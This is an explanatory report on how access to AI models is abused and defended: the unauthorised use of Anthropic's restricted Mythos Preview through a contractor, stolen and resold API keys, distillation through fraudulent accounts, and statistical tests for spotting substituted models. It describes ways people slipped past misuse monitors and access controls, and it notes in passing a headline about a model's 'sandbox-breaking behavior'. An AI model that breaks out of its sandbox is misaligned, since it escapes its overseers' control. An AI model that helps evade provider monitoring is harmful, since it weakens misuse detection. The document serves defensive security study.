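Bloomberg made the story public in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relies on one anonymous source and material the source showed reporters. Anthropic has confirmed only part of the story.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| 7 April | A handful of people in a private online forum gain access | Bloomberg's source |
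| 7–21 April | The group uses the model regularly | Bloomberg's source, with screenshots and a live demonstration |
| 21 April | Bloomberg publishes its report | Public record |
| 22 April | Anthropic confirms to other media that it is investigating | Anthropic |

The source told Bloomberg that the group met on Discord, a chat service, to look for information about unreleased models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which reprints part of Bloomberg's report, says this person had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software for that work.

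The group then guessed where to find Mythos Preview online, based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. Details of that format had leaked in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers with training.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company says it has detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. This is only partly reassuring, because the restriction was meant to stop unapproved people from using the model, and they could do that without leaving the vendor's environment.

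Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since then. The contractor's name, the exact number of users and the date their access ended are still unknown. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, a claim the company has neither confirmed nor denied.

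### Three failures in order

Reports differ on what the group guessed to gain access. The Next Web says it guessed a web address, while an outside expert cited in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) says the users reportedly just changed a model name. Both could be true, because a program that uses a model through an API normally includes the model's name in each request.

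Suppose a contractor has permission to test "model-4", and someone changes the model name in the request to "model-5". The server should check that the API key is genuine and that its holder may use model-5. If it checks only that the key is genuine, anyone with a valid key who knows or guesses the name can use the new model. This would explain the reported access, but it is an inference because nobody has published the requests.

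Model names are hard to keep secret because they follow patterns that help customers remember them. If a pattern left 20 possible version labels and 60 possible dates, an attacker would have only 1,200 names to try. A long random name would be impractical to guess, but it could still leak through a log file or a colleague's message. The server therefore has to check that the user has permission to use the model, even when its name is hard to guess.

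**The contractor's access was probably broader than the work required.** If the group member's job had included testing Mythos Preview, nobody would have needed to guess the model's location. According to The Next Web, the weakness was the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a vendor with credentials.

IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) quotes a security adviser who also blames "shared credentials". That is plausible, since several people used the model, but Bloomberg's published account doesn't say how they shared access. The member may have given the others a password, set up a program that forwarded their requests, or typed in their prompts for them, and each method would require a different defence.

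**Nobody publicly reported the access for two weeks.** heise online's *Anthropic's dangerous AI Mythos* says the group allegedly used the model without Anthropic noticing. The source told Bloomberg that the group had asked for simple websites instead of running cybersecurity prompts, partly to avoid detection. A monitor that looked only for hacking requests would not have flagged those conversations.

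### Controls and the evidence they leave

| Weak point | Control | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Guessable address | Separate permission for each model, with refusal as the default | List of approved users for each model, and a log of refused requests |
| Shared access | Named accounts, with credentials tied to a device | Record linking each request to one person and one registered device |
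| Weak vendor controls | The same access rules for vendors as for the developer's own staff | Vendor's staff list matched against active accounts, and results of access tests |
| Unnoticed use | Alerts when an account does something new | Time of each alert, and what somebody did about it |

Requiring permission for each model is the most important of these, because it would make the guess useless. An auditor can easily test it by using a contractor's account to request a model the account isn't approved for, which the server should refuse. The insurer can apply the same rule at its own gateway by giving each contractor a separate key that works only with the models the contract covers.

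The operator can tie a credential to a device by keeping a private key in a security chip inside an approved laptop. The chip signs a new challenge at each login, so a copied password doesn't work on another computer. This would stop the contractor from sharing access by handing over a password, but not from running friends' prompts on the approved laptop.

Alerts can be based on which account uses a model, not only on what people ask it. An alert for any vendor account's first use of a restricted model could have gone off on 7 April, even if the first request was for a website. Somebody would still have needed to read the alert and know which vendors had approval.

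None of these controls stops an authorised person from sharing results. An approved tester who asks for a working attack can photograph the screen and send the picture to anyone. Logs can help investigators identify the tester afterwards, and background checks and contracts may discourage testers from sharing results. Approving fewer people is the surest way to reduce this risk.

### Whether the restriction failed

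David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If 3,000 people have access and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

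Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. There is no public evidence of this, though a method simple enough for hobbyists would have been easy for an intelligence service. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, wrongly dates the access to February but raises a fair concern about what would happen if criminals gained access next.

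However, a public release would have given the model to criminals from the first day. The reported group was small, and nobody has linked it to an attack. Its members used the model through a service, so Anthropic could cut them off, which it couldn't have done if they had copied the weights. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the approved partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so it needed the restriction to work for only a limited time.

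The restriction probably reduced the risk by keeping the number of users far below that of a public release. But nothing suggests that Anthropic's controls stopped this group from doing harm. The group says it chose not to try, and only one of its own members has publicly vouched for that. Restricted release therefore looks useful for delaying ordinary criminals but much less reliable against a determined state.

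Some defenders did not have access to Claude Mythos Preview. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* cites an Axios report that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no access while the Discord group was using the model.

### Later restricted releases in 2026

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which came out about a week after Mythos Preview. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that OpenAI limited the model to verified defenders on 30 April.

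Anthropic continued to restrict access to its Mythos models but gradually approved more users. In June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements before gaining access. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign users of certain advanced models unless they had a licence. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some existing partners kept access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost the access it had been offered. The government later allowed Anthropic to restore access to the newer Mythos 5 for some American organisations.

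In October Anthropic replaced its single level of special access with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes in detail:

| Tier | Permitted work | Approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, and finding and confirming flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

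Several of the rules address weaknesses like those in April. On Anthropic's API platform, an administrator assigns the special access to a particular workspace and adds only the people who need it. If an organisation in either of the two higher tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. These tiers also require company-controlled devices, background checks and phishing-resistant login.

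Anthropic is also phasing out long-lived API keys. The two higher tiers require API keys to be turned off on the API platform, and Defense Access will stop allowing them there on 15 December 2026. Programs can instead get temporary credentials by proving their identity, much as a build pipeline does under trusted publishing.

However, applicants attest to many of these controls themselves. Anthropic can count users and disable keys, but may find it harder to confirm that a customer checks its employees' backgrounds. The published rules cover customers, whereas the April access reportedly came through a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. The company does not appear to have said whether it now holds such contractors to the same rules. In October, AI agents reportedly reached the company's business systems through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's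 Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*), so its suppliers remain a concern.

Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Thirty days of records would have covered the whole two weeks in April. Some customers have permission to use the models without this retention. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a planned system in which customers would store the records themselves and Anthropic's automated monitoring would check them. An investigator might then depend on the customer for the original conversations.

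By November Anthropic was letting the public use the underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model, but that Fable, which anyone can use, has stronger safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a high-risk cybersecurity request, an older model answers instead. Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through a code-scanning product without joining the verification programme.

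This arrangement gives Anthropic a second barrier it lacked in April, because a classifier should screen the request when an ordinary user asks Fable for an attack. But someone who obtained a verified tester's permissions would face fewer blocks, so the server still has to check whether each account may use Mythos.

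## Stolen API keys and the resale of model access

A server that checks which models an account may use still can't verify who is sending the request. If a thief uses the insurer's API key, the provider's server answers because the key is genuine and has the right permissions. In August 2026, Unit 42's *Token Jacking* described cases in which attackers found keys that companies had accidentally exposed and used them within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them.

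Unit 42 calls this "token jacking" because some people call API keys tokens. "Token" also means a piece of text that providers charge for.

Unit 42 doesn't name the victims or say how many there were. Its parent company, like most companies that publish research on this kind of theft, sells products to protect against it. But Unit 42's own staff responded to these incidents, so its account is better evidence than the many vendor blogs that repeat other people's cases. Okta, which sells login software, also lists a loss of nearly $1 million, possibly the same one, along with losses of $600,000 and $25,000.

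### From a leaked key to the bill

Suppose one of the insurer's programmers leaves an API key in a script and uploads the script to a public repository. Automated bots watch GitHub and GitLab for such mistakes, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI Token Jacking*. The key could then pass through five stages:

1. **Theft.** A bot copies the key. Thieves also take keys from unsecured file shares, infected computers and, as in the LiteLLM attacks, machines that installed a malicious package.
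2. **Testing.** Software checks which of the stolen credentials still work. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports that criminals advertise these "checkers" alongside stolen logins.
3. **Pooling.** A reseller adds the key to a proxy known as a transfer station, which works much like the insurer's own gateway. It spreads requests across many keys and accounts. Many stations run one of two open-source programs, new-api and one-api.
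4. **Sale.** Customers buy credit anonymously, often through Chinese marketplaces such as Taobao. The station forwards their prompts to the provider with the stolen key and returns the answers.
5. **Billing.** The provider charges the insurer. Many providers set no spending limit by default and bill periodically, so the invoice may be the first sign of the theft.

In some of its cases, Unit 42 traced large numbers of malicious requests to sites running new-api. It says victims have very little chance of recovering the money.

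### What $1 million buys

At $20 per million output tokens, and ignoring the charge for prompts, $1 million buys

$1,000,000 ÷ $20 × 1,000,000 = 50 billion tokens.

At $20 per million tokens, a $1 million bill covers 50 billion tokens. A model writing 100 tokens per second would need almost 16 years to produce that much text, so a thief needs many customers to run up that bill quickly. Unit 42 says a transfer station can make tens of millions of requests a day. Ten million requests with 1,000-token answers would cost $200,000 a day, or $1 million in five days.

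The reseller earns much less than the victim loses. At a typical discount of 80%, customers would pay $200,000 for that $1 million of usage. A reseller who paid full price for it would lose $800,000, which makes stolen keys attractive.

### How a cap and an alert limit the loss

If a stolen key has no spending cap, the loss is the thief's spending rate multiplied by the time until someone disables the key. A daily cap limits the loss to at most the cap multiplied by the number of calendar days on which the key worked for the thief.

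Suppose the insurer normally spends $200 a day, sets a cap of $500 and asks for an alert at $300. A thief with enough customers to spend $200,000 a day steals the key. The most the insurer could have to pay, including for its own use, is roughly:

| | Someone disables the key 12 hours after the alert | Nobody notices for 30 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| No cap | $100,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Daily cap of $500 | $1,000 | $15,000 |

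The figure of $1,000 allows for a theft shortly before midnight, which would use up two days' caps.

A real case had a similar pattern on a smaller scale. PointGuard AI's *When a Stolen AI API Key Becomes an $82,000 Problem* relays a report in The Register about a developer who usually spent a couple of hundred dollars a month on Google's Gemini. A thief used the developer's key to run up more than $82,000 in about 48 hours. A daily cap of $50 would have limited the bill to at most $150, because 48 hours can touch three calendar days. An alert alone would have helped less, because the thief could have spent about $13,700 if the developer had slept through it for eight hours.

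These limits hold only if the provider enforces the cap immediately. If it updated its spending figures only once an hour, a thief with the insurer's key could spend another $8,300 before the cap took effect. Even with immediate enforcement, the thief would use up the $500 in under four minutes, and the claims assistant would then stop working until the next day. Giving each application its own key and budget would keep the insurer's other applications running.

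A cap offers little protection if the attacker takes over an administrator's account instead of stealing a key. Unit 42 says that attackers use such accounts to create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off alerts.

### Why people buy from resellers

People buy model access from resellers partly because it is cheaper. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions. People in China often can't buy access to American models directly, because China blocks some of them and some providers refuse to sell there. Resellers also tend to accept cryptocurrency and ask for little personal information.

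Not all of this access comes from stolen keys. A service called Poison Claude told customers that it used accounts with free introductory credit, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business gives new customers. It charged 5% to 15% of the official price per token. A status page that its operators accidentally left open showed 881 users. Another service, Ecomagent, claimed to use credits meant for startups. Google offers some AI startups up to $350,000 in credits. Both services were small, and Okta thinks the Chinese-language market is much larger.

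Free trials also attract bots. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service, from only 251 internet addresses. Its blog dates the attempts to the three years up to July 2026, but Kirk, who works for Okta, says they took place within one month. It is therefore unclear how fast the bots were working.

### What buyers and providers lose

A transfer station has to read each prompt to forward it, so its operator can keep a copy. If a programmer uses one to fix an employer's software, the operator may get the source code and any passwords in it. Okta says that resellers have an incentive to sell these records as training data.

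There is some evidence of a market for conversations with AI models. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime trained a model partly on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. The article doesn't say where the vendors got the conversations. Buyers of resold model access may receive answers from a cheaper model than the one they paid for.

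The provider loses track of who is using its model. If one of the station's customers asks for help with ransomware, the request appears to the provider to come from the insurer. Banning the account cuts off the insurer but not the customer, whose next request goes out under someone else's key. A monitor that looks for suspicious series of requests may also fail, because the station can spread one person's requests over many accounts and mix them with other people's. Kirk points out that this makes it harder for investigators to trace an attack to its source.

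### Stolen logins from 5,871 infected computers

Thieves can also take over an account without its API key. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords, browser data and keys from a computer, and criminals sell the stolen data in bulk. Okta examined a free sample of such data that somebody posted on Telegram, a messaging service, on 2 August 2026. The sample came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

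The table shows some of the session tokens Okta found. A session token is a string that keeps a browser logged in.

| Provider | Session tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
| Cursor (a code editor) | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the machines contained AI-related session tokens is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related. The same login also opens Gmail and Google's other services. Anthropic's tokens, a better guide to AI accounts, appeared on about 7% of the machines. The table omits OpenAI, which uses a different kind of token. Okta found 2,937 encrypted tokens of that kind, most from OpenAI.

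The sample also contained 24 working API keys for four AI services, or about one for every 245 machines. That is a low rate, but criminals collect far more data than this every day.

A thief who steals a login session can get past a second login factor because most websites check that factor only at login. After the user enters a password and a code from a phone, the site gives the browser a session token, which the browser sends with every later request as proof that the user has logged in. A thief who copies the token into another browser can use the account without entering the password or the code.

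Okta judged the tokens by their expiry dates, but a site may already have cancelled some of them, or may block a session that suddenly moves to another country. Thieves use proxies to make their location look normal.

Device-bound sessions are a better defence. They depend on a private key that stays on the computer, so a copied token soon stops working elsewhere. Chrome 145 for Windows has supported them since March 2026, but each website has to add support too. They also wouldn't stop malware from using the account on the infected computer.

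### Extraction through fraudulent accounts

Some buyers want a model's answers as training data. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, is a normal technique, but Anthropic forbids competitors to use Claude for it without permission. In 2026 the company made three sets of accusations against Chinese AI developers:

| Date | Accused | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
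|---|---|---:|---:|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba, the largest of seven companies | Over 3,500 | Over 151 million |

The June figures come from a letter to two senators and cover 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. They average about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so a limit on each account would have missed most of this activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company instead looks for coordinated accounts that send many similar prompts about the same few skills. One resale network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction with ordinary customers'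 requests to hide it.

The September figures cover May to July. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Alibaba's activity peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. With 3,500 accounts, that would be about 860 per account, a volume that should be much easier to notice. The periods covered by Anthropic's June and September figures overlap, and the reports don't explain why the September figures include far fewer accounts.

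Anthropic also claims that Moonshot secretly sent its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's work. If so, those customers were unknowingly using a resale service. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic received working credentials for a Russian government database in similar traffic through DeepSeek.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has used the allegations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. It says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms, but outsiders can't check most of this. American security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September, naming six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That lends the claims some support,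 though the agencies may have relied partly on data from Anthropic and the other firms.

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded by publication. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times by 25 June. The newspaper's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the claim about fraudulent accounts.

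### What providers and courts have done

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. The check makes fraudulent accounts harder to create, but it doesn't stop a thief from using the key of a customer who has already passed it. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on startups, security researchers and educational accounts, which fraudsters had often impersonated.

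Providers ban the accounts they find, but Anthropic says that resale networks replace them. Okta reports that some providers respond to a suspected takeover by logging the user out and removing the saved payment card, which limits the victim's bill. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to share information about extraction attempts, according to Music Business Worldwide.

MeriTalk reports that American agencies have advised AI companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they detect malicious distillation. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but if a provider wrongly suspected a legitimate customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

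In December 2024, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against a group it calls Storm-2139, alleging that the group used stolen customer keys to reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and resold the access. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group used, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra cites the group as a leading example of this kind of theft. A lawsuit can take down a website and identify its operators, but it is too slow to protect a customer whose key is already in use.

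### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What a thief could still do | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for each key | Spend up to the cap and interrupt the service | The service may stop on an unusually busy day |
| Approved models only | Use the approved models | Someone has to update the list when a project changes models |
| Approved networks only | Use the key from a machine inside the network | Home workers and some cloud programs need a fixed route |
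| Short-lived credentials | Use one until it expires, or steal whatever issues new ones | Programs have to renew their credentials |
| Keys kept out of code | Take keys from a running program or the gateway | Teams have to set up and maintain a separate key store |
| Alerts for unusual spending | Spend until somebody responds | False alarms, and someone has to be on call |

The insurer should set budgets first, because this takes minutes and caps the bill even if every other defence fails. Restricting keys to approved networks would do the most to stop resale, since a transfer station sends requests from its own servers. A gateway makes the restriction easier, because the provider then needs to accept requests from only one place.

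Restricting which models a key can use matters most when the models' prices differ widely. If the stolen key worked only with a model priced at $1 per million tokens, the 50 billion tokens would cost $50,000 instead of $1 million.

Short-lived credentials suit programs that run in the cloud, where the platform can renew them automatically. They are more trouble for a programmer testing an idea on a laptop, who may go back to a permanent key. A separate test key capped at $5 a day would be a reasonable compromise.

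If a key leaks into public code, the programmer should revoke it before deleting the file, because a bot may already have copied it.

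## Testing from outside which model an API serves

A transfer station can cheat its own customers as well as the owners of the stolen keys. Customers request a model by name, but nothing in the text they receive proves which model wrote it. Customers of a legitimate company that hosts open-weight models face the same uncertainty. Model substitution, which means serving a model other than the one promised, such as a cheaper or altered one, can save the seller money on every answer.

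### An audit of three resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 resellers whose addresses appeared in the code or text of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models from each of three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H. They sent the same questions to the resellers and to the official APIs.

The largest gap was on questions from American medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% correctly through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a legal test it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. Reseller A's version of Gemini-2.5-pro lost 40 points on a mathematics competition. Reseller E's average loss in mathematics and science was under 3 points.

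The researchers also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Another model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. Under one jailbreak, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official API but only about 0.67 through the resellers, so anyone testing its safety through a reseller would have thought it safer than it was. Under a different jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored higher through reseller A than through the official API, but only by 0.04 to 0.02.

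### How strong the evidence of substitution is

Bad answers don't prove that a reseller used a different model. To test for substitution directly, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a program that sends a set of questions and reports which model in its database gives the most similar answers. The table shows its closest match for each product, with "same" where the match agreed with the label.

| Model on sale | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
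|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5-mini | Same | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Same |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Same | Same | Same |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

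Eleven of the 24 products failed the LLMmap test. In tests on servers the researchers had set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of those running a substitute. At that false-alarm rate, 24 products that all ran the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain eleven failures.

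The individual matches are less convincing than the total. The "GPT-5" that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the mathematics competition, which a model of that size could hardly have done. LLMmap can only match a service to models in its database, so these resellers may have been serving a strong model that wasn't in it, or GPT-5 with altered settings. In four other cases the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to provide.

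The evidence that reseller A substituted another model for DeepSeek-Reasoner is stronger. The answers resembled those of DeepSeek-Chat, a version that doesn't reason at length before answering, and the mathematics score fell by 39 points. Reseller H's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, although H charged 9% more than the official price. When the researchers tested the real Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 43% on a set of hard science questions, against 45% for the official GPT-4o-mini, so a customer who tried only questions like those would probably not have noticed the switch. The gap was wider on the mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14%.

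The three resellers with the worst medical scores passed the fingerprint test for Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. All three gave the official answer to between 49.57% and 49.65% of the medical questions. Such close results point to a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or a setting in the researchers' requests that all three handled the same way.

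*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had published.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues used a two-sample test, which needs no help from the provider. The tester puts the same questions to the suspect API and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Their measure of the gap is called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

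MMD² = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the suspect set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. For one-word answers, the tester can set the similarity to 1 if two words are identical and 0 if they differ. The formula then reduces to the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i in the two sets.

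Suppose the insurer asks the official API and a reseller 100 times each for a random number between 1 and 100, and gets only three different answers:

| Answer | Official API | Reseller | Squared difference in shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 42 | 50 | 30 | 0.04 |
| 37 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 57 | 20 | 40 | 0.04 |

The total is 0.08. To check whether chance could explain it, the insurer splits all 200 answers at random into two groups of 100, calculates the gap between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. The average gap is about 0.013, and fewer than 1 in 200 random splits produce a gap of 0.08 or more, so the two sources almost certainly differ. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues' test measures similarity by comparing two texts position by position.

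Zhang and colleagues ran this test on 66 combinations of reseller, model and question set and found a significant difference in 40. When they ran it on their own servers, it raised false alarms 5% of the time and missed 19% of substitutes, many more than LLMmap did. The insurer also can't learn from the test why the answers differ.

### Fingerprints from single words

Models are bad at choosing at random, and each has a different bias. In Bruckner's tests, published in July 2026, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time he asked for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, while GPT-4o's answers varied between 42, 37 and 57.

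He used this habit to fingerprint 165 models. He wrote a total of 40 questions in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, asking for such things as a random number, a colour, a city and a coin flip. He put each question to most models 30 times and to the most expensive ones 15 times, and collecting all the answers cost $34.44. To verify an endpoint, a tester repeats some of the questions and measures how much the answers differ from the advertised model's fingerprint.

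The tester has to decide how large a distance to allow. Lowering the limit catches more endpoints that serve a different model from the one claimed, but it also rejects more that serve the right one. The equal error rate, measured at the limit where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common, was 7.3% with all 40 questions and 10.6% with eight. The eight-question test takes about 120 one-word answers.

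With an error rate of 7.3%, the test can identify endpoints that deserve a closer look, but it is not accurate enough to justify accusing a company of fraud. If 5 of 100 endpoints were substitutes, the test would catch four or five of them and flag about seven genuine ones. The true error rate may be higher, because the 7.3% comes from comparing two halves of the same set of answers. Bruckner's test was less accurate when he compared the same model at different hosting companies.

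Ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Typical pairs of different models are much further apart than that closest 5%, so Bruckner overstates the result when he writes that these ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. He lists harmless explanations for the differences, such as updated weights or permitted compression.

Bruckner's most striking match was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model. Palmyra's fingerprint was as close to that of an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. His method excludes models whose reasoning users can't switch off, including some of the most capable commercial models.

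### A few odd answers among many

A provider trying to cheat without being caught would use a different model for only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this case. Its method requires the weights of the claimed model but no special help from the provider.

The tester runs each returned answer through a local copy of the model, which gives the probability of every word in it. An improbable word is surprising, and some surprise is normal, so the method compares the total with what the model itself would expect:

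z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.

An answer with z above 3 is very unusual for the claimed model. The method has to allow for temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, because many providers legitimately choose their own. Changing the temperature makes the whole batch of answers more or less surprising, whereas substituting another model makes a few answers stand out. API-TAIL therefore first finds the temperature that best fits the batch, then counts the answers that are still very unusual. In the main tests, it flagged a provider if this count exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 5 to 8 out of 200 answers depending on the model and the type of request.

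The test wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits at any of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. When a substitute model produced 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Older methods detected none of the 10% substitutions in the settings the company compared, though the company had adapted those methods itself.

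The method was least effective at detecting substitution by the previous release of the same model. In one setting, a quarter of the answers sold as Qwen3.8-27B came from the older Qwen3.6-27B, and the audit detected this at most 7% of the time. This weakness matters because a provider may find it easy to substitute an older release it already has installed.

### Re-running an answer with the same seed

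The tester can check almost every word of the output with a little cooperation from the provider. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the serving software adds random noise to the scores before choosing the highest. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. A tester who has the seed and the model's weights can work out which token the provider should have chosen.

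Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a test on this idea, called Token-DiFR. At temperature T, the software chooses the token i with the largest value of

ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score and gᵢ the seeded noise. Suppose T is 1 and the insurer's assistant is completing the sentence "The claim is ...". The tester calculates:

| Word | Model's score | Noise | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
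| covered | 4.21 | 1.10 | 5.31 |
| valid | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| denied | 3.10 | −0.40 | 2.70 |

The tester would choose "covered". An honest provider might still return "valid", because rounding varies between chips and a change of 0.02 in one score is enough to reverse the top two. Token-DiFR therefore measures how far the returned word's score fell short of the winner's, rather than requiring an exact match. The shortfall of 0.01 for "valid" looks like rounding, but the shortfall of 2.61 for "denied" looks too large for that.

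The tester caps extreme values, averages the shortfall over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from trusted machines running the right model. In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched exactly. Many altered models also matched on more than 95%, so a few sentences of output may not be enough to detect an altered model.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, is often the change a customer most wants to detect. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy is cheaper to run, but each weight can take only 16 different values, so the answers change slightly.

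Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen batch from the altered model scores higher than one from the unaltered model, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Karvonen and colleagues used a stricter version that considers only thresholds at which the test flags at most 1% of batches from the unaltered model.

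Subtler changes took more text to detect. Detecting reduced precision in the KV cache, the model's working memory, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest comparison set included different types of GPU. Results improved when the tester used the same hardware and software as the provider.

The check is much faster if the provider also sends small summaries of the model's internal calculations. The researchers' version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But it shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A dishonest provider could write any answer and then run it through the right model to produce the summaries, though this would use up the computing time that substitution was supposed to save.

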